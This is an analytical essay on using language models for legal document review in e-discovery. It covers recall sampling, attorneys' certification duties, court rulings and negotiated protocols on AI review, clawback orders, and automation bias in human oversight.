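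Suppose a language model produced the 12,000 documents in the earlier example and missed 3,000 others. The firm asks the same model, with slightly different instructions, to judge the discard sample, and it flags only seven of the 68 messages it missed the first time. The firm estimates that it missed about 300 documents and reports 97% recall, when the true figure is 75%. Hiding the first answers from the model doesn't help, because it makes the same mistakes on the second reading.

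A different model would probably share fewer of these errors, but the firm can't assume that it shares none. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) gives an example from academic literature screening. Four screening procedures had all rejected 209 records, about 18% of the set. A later run with the language model GPT-5.4 kept 13 of them, and when the researchers reread those 13, they found that two should have gone forward for a full reading. Several procedures can therefore agree on a rejection and still be wrong. Two out of 13 isn't an estimate of elusion, though, because the researchers reread only the records GPT-5.4 had kept and left the other 196 unchecked.

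Planting errors is one way to test a checker before relying on it. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025), researchers put deliberate mistakes into data that people had extracted from studies, then asked a language model to review the work. The model made some useful suggestions and confidently cited page numbers, but it caught few of the planted mistakes. It is older than current models, and giving it many documents at once may have made its task harder. The method is still sound, and a law firm could use it by mixing documents with known answers into the checker's sample.

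Gienapp and colleagues propose training a small model on one person's judgements about one topic. Training on 128 human judgements per topic was enough to improve comparisons between search systems, and the resulting rankings correlated closely with rankings based on human judgements. That might help a firm choose between review tools, but it is weaker support for certifying a production, because a model can rank systems correctly and still misjudge how many documents each one missed. The model also learns any mistakes in the judgements used to train it.

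A language model can still help find missed documents if a lawyer confirms what it flags. Suppose a second model searches the whole discard pile and flags 500 documents, and a lawyer agrees that 200 of them are responsive. The team then knows it missed at least 200 and can add them to the production. But to estimate how many more remain, the team needs a random sample that a person has judged blind.

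## Signing for the review: professional duties and what courts ask

Once the sample results are in, a lawyer for the pump manufacturer signs the response sent to the factory with the documents. She may have read only a few hundred of them herself. Her incentive to look for the model's errors depends on what she promises by signing and whether anyone is likely to test that promise.

### What the signature promises

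In US federal courts, Rule 26(g) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires at least one attorney of record to sign every discovery response. By signing, she certifies the response to the best of her "knowledge, information, and belief formed after a reasonable inquiry". When she signs a party's disclosures (the basic information each side must provide without a request), she also certifies that they are "complete and correct". McConnell (2019), writing on a blog for lawyers who defend drug and device makers, points out that the "complete and correct" standard doesn't cover responses to the other side's requests, although some plaintiffs' lawyers have argued that it does.

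A lawyer who signs a discovery response certifies that it follows the rules, serves no improper purpose such as delay, and is not unreasonable or unduly burdensome. According to the official notes to the rule, her signature also certifies that she made a reasonable effort to ensure that the client handed over the responsive documents available to it. A lawyer who signs for a review with 75% recall has therefore not certified anything false, but she breaks the rule if she had no reasonable basis for thinking the search was adequate.

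A court must impose a sanction if a lawyer breaks Rule 26(g) without substantial justification, but Carlton Fields' *The Role of Rule 26(g) in E-Discovery* observes that courts have used the rule sparingly in disputes over electronic documents. Its main example is *Branhaven v. BeefTek* (2013), in which a Maryland court imposed sanctions because the plaintiff's counsel "had done little, or nothing" to inquire before signing. A lawyer who runs a well-known tool and accepts its output without testing it has done much more than that and would be harder to fault.

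Rule 26 also requires a party to correct a response if it learns that the response is materially incomplete. A team that samples its discard pile and finds 38 responsive documents may have to act on that finding. The duty to correct could therefore discourage testing, because a team that never samples has no such finding to act on. The duty of reasonable inquiry should counteract this, but only if courts regard testing as part of a reasonable inquiry.

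### How much checking the ethics rules require

Lawyers also answer to professional regulators. Most US states base their rules on the American Bar Association's model rules, which require lawyers to be competent, keep up with the benefits and risks of relevant technology, and supervise junior lawyers and outside helpers. A partner can't satisfy these duties by pointing out that a contract reviewer or vendor made the decision.

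ABA Formal Opinion 512, published in July 2024, applies the rules to generative AI. It warns that a lawyer who relies on a tool's output without "an appropriate degree of independent verification or review" could breach the duty of competence. The appropriate degree depends on the tool and the task. In one example close to document review, a lawyer who uses a tool to summarise a large set of contracts need not read them all if she has already read a smaller subset herself and found the tool's summaries of it accurate.

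That is sampling, and if she reads each contract before its summary, she forms her own view first. But the opinion doesn't specify how many contracts she should read or how accurate the summaries must be. A summary is also easier to test than a rejection, because she can find an omitted clause in the contract in front of her but may never open a document that the tool rejected.

The opinion also suggests that a lawyer may need to check a tool's output less if her past experience with it gives her a reasonable basis for relying on it. An article in the National Law Review calls this inconsistent, because the same opinion describes generative AI as "a rapidly moving target". Experience with last month's version may be a poor guide to today's. The criticism is fair, although a lawyer whose tool has changed arguably no longer has a reasonable basis for relying on it. A review team can ask the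 vendor to keep one version in place for the whole project, or rerun the same test documents after each update. Otherwise, months of accurate suggestions will lead reviewers to trust a model that the vendor may since have replaced.

### Predictive coding in the courts, 2012 to 2016

The leading US decisions on TAR came from Andrew Peck, a magistrate judge in New York. In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), the parties had agreed to use predictive coding on about three million emails but disagreed about how to use it. Peck approved a plan under which the defendant would show the plaintiffs the non-privileged documents it used for training and sample the discarded documents at the end. He refused to let the defendant fix the cut-off at the top 40,000 documents before anyone had seen the results. When the plaintiffs complained that the plan would excuse the defendant's lawyers from certifying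 a complete production, he answered that the rule they cited required no such certificate and that, with so many emails, no lawyer could honestly give one, whatever the search method.

In 2015, in *Rio Tinto v. Vale*, Peck wrote that it was now "black letter law" that courts would permit TAR when the producing party wanted it. He warned against holding TAR to a higher standard than keywords or manual review. A requesting party that doubted the training could look instead at estimates of recall, gaps in the production and samples of rejected documents.

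In *Hyles v. New York City* (2016), the plaintiff wanted the city to use TAR, but the city preferred keyword searches. Peck thought TAR was the better method but refused to impose it, because the party that holds the documents is best placed to choose how to search them. The city's search had to be reasonable and proportionate, even if a better method was available.

The English High Court reached a similar position in *Pyrrho Investments v MWB Property* (2016). Both sides had agreed to predictive coding for more than three million documents, and Master Matthews approved it. He had seen no evidence that it was less accurate than manual review alone. He also expected software that applied one senior lawyer's approach throughout to be more consistent than dozens of junior reviewers working separately.

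These decisions concern whether a method was acceptable and a process was fair. None of them required a party to show that reviewers would notice the model's mistakes. Peck's list in *Rio Tinto* includes evidence suited to finding missed documents, but a court usually sees that evidence only if the parties agreed to exchange it or the requesting party found grounds to demand it.

### A language model makes the final call

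In *Guardrails Before Greenlights* (January 2026), the law firm Winston & Strawn predicted that human judgement would remain central that year to deciding which documents go to the other side, and that courts would set some early limits without endorsing full automation. Within six months, a federal court in California let a party go ahead with a plan for a language model to make the final decisions on responsiveness.

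*Schulte v. LinkedIn* is a class action that accuses LinkedIn of monopolising professional networking. ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* describes LinkedIn's plan for reviewing documents. LinkedIn first applied 25 search strings to the files of 19 people, which left 204,444 documents. Relativity aiR, an LLM review tool, would then label each document, and people would review samples from each label as quality control.

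The plaintiffs asked Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler to forbid the keyword culling, to make LinkedIn run the tool on every file, and to order disclosure of elusion estimates, error rates and the number of human reviewers. She refused all three requests. According to eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery Over Defendant's Use of Relativity aiR Denied* (2026), she held that an earlier order in the case required LinkedIn only to disclose that it was using TAR, which it had done. To get more, the plaintiffs had to show "a specific deficiency" in the production, and the size of the document set was not one. They also hadn't shown that any search string was too narrow, though she told both sides to discuss the strings further.

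Peck, now at the law firm DLA Piper, and a colleague call this the first federal decision to accept generative AI for final responsiveness calls. DLA Piper (2026) presents it as a continuation of *Da Silva Moore*. The acceptance is limited, because the plaintiffs never objected to the model making those calls and Beeler did not need to rule on the point. The order also doesn't bind other courts. Much of the commentary on it comes from firms that advise producing parties or from companies that sell review software, and both have reason to welcome it.

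Paul Hastings' *When the AI Is the Reviewer* contrasts AI review with TAR, which it says assumes an attorney at the centre of the review. That assumption usually holds for documents above the cut-off, but it never held for the discard pile. LinkedIn's plan therefore changes more for the documents the model accepts, most of which nobody has to read for responsiveness, than for those it rejects.

The human samples are the main protection against the model's errors, but their value depends on details that the plaintiffs couldn't obtain. HaystackID's *"Search, Forward" with AI* reports that the plaintiffs asked how LinkedIn would resolve conflicts between the model's coding and the attorneys', and that LinkedIn declined to disclose more. Suppose the model rejects 150,000 documents, and attorneys find ten responsive ones in a sample of 500. If LinkedIn corrects only those ten, about 3,000 other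 responsive documents remain rejected. LinkedIn could instead treat the ten errors as evidence that the model's instructions are faulty, reword them, and rerun the model.

The New York Law Journal's *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (2026) attributes LinkedIn's success to the process around the tool, including sampling and validation. But Beeler accepted the process without seeing any results. As ComplexDiscovery notes, only the producing party has the data needed to measure elusion, and a requesting party must find a gap in the production before it can ask for that data. For example, the factory's lawyers would have to notice that an engineer's emails stop for the three weeks after a leak.

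### What parties have agreed to do for themselves

Parties can agree on stricter terms in a protocol for searching and producing electronic documents, then ask the court to adopt it. In February 2025, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and Tesla filed a *Proposed Second Stipulated Order* (2025) in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Under the proposal, if a party intends to use TAR or generative AI "as a substitute for attorney responsiveness review", both sides must try to agree on the process and on a statistically sound way to measure recall. The proposal doesn't specify how many documents people must read.

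Another of its clauses bears directly on automation bias. A party may not withhold a document that it knows, or reasonably should know, is responsive on the ground that the electronic search failed to find it. Under such a clause, a lawyer who had heard about the failed seal in Rotterdam could not use a low score to justify withholding the message that mentions it.

The discovery protocol in *James v. Cerebras Systems*, a copyright suit by authors against a maker of AI chips and models, went much further in July 2026. eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) reports that the parties negotiated its terms and a magistrate judge approved them. A party using AI must disclose the model and its version, any culling done beforehand, and all the instructions it gives the model. It must show the other side any change to those instructions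 within three business days. It must also sample the documents that the AI excluded, with a margin of error of 2 percentage points at 95% confidence.

In *The First Stipulated ESI Protocol For Generative AI Review*, a podcast episode for litigators, Twigger describes the protocol's requirements for human oversight. People must confirm privilege decisions and check for invented content, misclassification and summaries that leave too much out. The producing party must identify who carried out the oversight and report how many documents they reviewed manually. Counsel "remains responsible" for the accuracy and completeness of every production, which on its face is a stronger commitment than Rule 26(g) requires for a response.

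Sharing the instructions may be the most useful of these terms, because an opponent can then object to a narrow definition before the model applies it thousands of times. Twigger, a practising lawyer, says she would never have agreed to any of the terms, and both she and eDiscovery Today note that such instructions may count as confidential attorney work product. She suspects Cerebras's lawyers, some of whom also defend OpenAI, wanted to avoid fighting over each question separately.

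The protocol also sets an expectation that elusion will not exceed 3%, and the parties must discuss corrective steps if it does. Twigger calls that figure aggressive. Whether it is depends on how rare the responsive documents are. In the pump review, the team produced 6,000 responsive documents, wrongly rejected 400 and left 85,000 documents unread. With elusion of 3%, the unread pile would contain 2,550 responsive documents and recall would be 67%. If the pile held 850,000 documents, the same 3% would be 25,500 responsive ones, and recall would be

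6,000 ÷ (6,000 + 400 + 25,500) = 19%.

The Cerebras parties must also report recall, which would expose the problem. A firm that copies only the 3% limit into its next agreement would lose this protection.

In December 2025, an English tribunal, the Competition Appeal Tribunal, was more cautious than Beeler about what the model may do alone. It declined to require or forbid AI-assisted review in *Gormsen v. Meta*. ComplexDiscovery, relying on a law firm's summary, reports that the tribunal found the technology acceptable where it assists human review under rigorous checks, but doubted that language-model tools could handle a case that complex.

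| Case | Who set the terms | What people have to do |
|---|---|---|
| *EEOC v. Tesla*, February 2025 | The parties, in a proposed order | Try to agree on a recall test if AI replaces attorney review |
| *Gormsen v. Meta*, December 2025 | No AI method prescribed | The tribunal accepted AI as an aid to human review under rigorous checks |
| *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, July 2026 | LinkedIn, within an earlier order on TAR | Review samples from each category of label |
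| *James v. Cerebras*, July 2026 | The parties, with the court's approval | Confirm privilege decisions, look for the model's typical errors, sample the excluded documents |

As reported, none of these terms requires the people checking to work without seeing the model's label. "Confirming" a privilege decision could mean reading the email and deciding afresh, or seeing the label and clicking to agree. The 2018 order in the Broiler Chicken case, with its shuffled sample, came closer to testing the reviewers than any of these terms do.

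Courts can order more when a party gives them a reason. A day after Beeler's order appeared on the docket, the same court heard a challenge to conventional TAR in *FTC v. Uber*. DISCO, which sells review software, reports that the requesting party questioned the tool's responsiveness rate and that the parties had no agreement on transparency. The court ordered production of a sample of the non-responsive documents used in training. JD Supra's *2026 eDiscovery Guidance from 2025 Cases* describes a June 2025 order in another case that let Uber examine samples of plaintiffs' social media activity and dispute their lawyers' decisions about what was responsive. Both orders let a party look at documents that the other side had rejected, though neither mainly concerned generative AI.

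### How clawback changes the cost of a mistake

In US courts, a party that hands over a privileged document may waive the privilege, which means losing the right to keep the document confidential. Under Rule 502(b) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, an accidental disclosure does not waive the privilege if the party took reasonable steps to prevent it and acted promptly to correct the mistake. If the manufacturer's reviewers accepted the model's "not privileged" labels without reading the documents, the factory can argue that the manufacturer did not take reasonable steps.

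Under Rule 502(d), a court can rule out this argument in advance by ordering that disclosure in the case waives no privilege or work-product protection, either there or in any other federal or state proceeding. The Cerebras protocol contains such a term. Under such an order, the manufacturer could demand the return of a memo it had produced by mistake without having to defend how it reviewed its documents.

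An order preventing waiver lowers the cost of over-reliance, which weakens the case for paying people to prevent it. Suppose a second reading would cost $20,000 and keep ten privileged memos from being disclosed. Without an order, each disclosed memo costs the client an average of $3,000, of which $2,500 reflects the risk of waiver and $500 the harm of the other side having read it. The second reading prevents $30,000 in losses, so it is worth paying for. With an order, only the $500 remains, so the reading prevents $5,000 in losses and a cost-conscious client will skip it.

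The figures are invented, and $500 would be far too low for a damaging memo, because the factory's lawyers can't forget what they have read. A sensible client would get the order and still pay for human reading where the risk is greatest. The ethics rules require lawyers to make reasonable efforts to keep a client's information confidential, whatever the court has ordered about waiver.

A Rule 502(d) order protects the producing party from the consequences of sending too much. No order can offer similar protection when the review misses a responsive document, because the omission harms the party that never received it.

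### Mistakes that opponents can look up

Lawyers' best-known failures with generative AI involve court filings that cite nonexistent cases. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York lawyer used ChatGPT for research and drafted a brief with six invented decisions. A colleague signed it without reading any of the cases. The airline's lawyers couldn't find them and told the judge, who fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

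A public database of such cases, kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin, had passed 500 worldwide by November 2025. Many involved people who represented themselves, and we can't tell from the total how many filings were sound. But the cases do show that a signature doesn't guarantee that the signer checked the filing. The federal rule on court filings also requires a reasonable inquiry, and anyone can verify a citation in a minute or two. Some lawyers still signed without checking, even after the early cases had made headlines.

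An opponent has good reason to look up a citation and needs only a legal database to do it. The factory has no similar way to check for the message about Rotterdam, though it might learn of the message if a Dutch customer kept a copy or an engineer mentioned it when giving evidence.

That sort of luck exposed one of the largest known failures of this kind, which involved no trained model. In *Qualcomm v. Broadcom*, a Qualcomm witness admitted under questioning near the end of a trial that she had received certain emails. Qualcomm turned out to have withheld more than 46,000 relevant documents. In 2008 a magistrate judge ordered the company to pay Broadcom about $8.5 million and sanctioned several of its outside lawyers. She withdrew the sanctions against the lawyers in 2010, after a further hearing, because she found that the lawyers had not acted in bad faith.

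If lawyers sometimes fail to check citations, which opponents can easily test, fear of being caught is unlikely to make them check the documents an AI review discarded. The lack of a similar list of cases about documents that an AI review missed is therefore no evidence that such misses are rare.

### Whether a human signature improves anything

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for such oversight. He found that people are often unable to do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies can make a faulty system look acceptable because a person is nominally in charge. He proposes that institutions should have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works.

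In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Accounts of an accident often blame the person nearest the controls, even though that person had little power over how the system behaved, and this protects the system and the organisation that built it.

Contract reviewers fit her description well. Suppose the manufacturer's firm shows them the model's label, expects 60 decisions an hour and requires a typed reason whenever they overturn the label. When a privileged memo goes out, the audit log will contain the name of the reviewer who clicked to agree, but probably not the name of the manager who set the pace or the vendor who designed the screen. A rule that a person must confirm every privilege decision can then give the firm someone to blame without making such disclosures any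 less likely.

The signing lawyer usually has more control than Elish's operators, who mostly could not change the process they were responsible for. She can insist on a blind sample, have the labels hidden, slow the review or refuse to sign, so Rule 26(g) places responsibility on someone who can change the process. She knows she may have to explain it to a judge, which gives her a reason to ask how many documents the sample contained and who judged them. She has less control when the client chose the software, and she may then be as exposed as the interviewee who observed that nobody can effectively blame a program.

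Some experimental evidence suggests that accountability can reduce automation bias. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) told participants in a flight simulation that they would have to answer for different aspects of their work. Those accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. Accountability for other aspects did not have this effect. The participants were students who made their own decisions on the spot, whereas a partner signs for thousands of decisions made by other people.

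The finding still suggests that a firm should hold contract reviewers responsible for their accuracy on planted documents, because reviewers who answer only for documents per hour have no reason to read. The signing lawyer would similarly be responsible for a short record of what she tested before signing, including the failed tests. ComplexDiscovery argues that when nobody reads most of the documents, the reasonable inquiry has to lie in the instructions, the sampling and the validation records, and that a lawyer who can't explain them will struggle to defend her signature. Beeler's order lets her withhold those records until someone identifies a gap, but she will need them then.

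Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to stay aware of the tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on the output, which the article calls automation bias, and to disregard or override the system. An amendment in July 2026 delayed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk.

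A law firm's document review is not normally among those uses. The category for the administration of justice covers systems intended to help a judicial authority, or someone acting on its behalf, research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to the facts. It also covers similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, such as a tool that helps an arbitrator weigh the evidence. A firm that sorts its client's emails for production is working for a party, so Article 14 gives the factory no right to ask how the manufacturer's reviewers used the model's suggestions.
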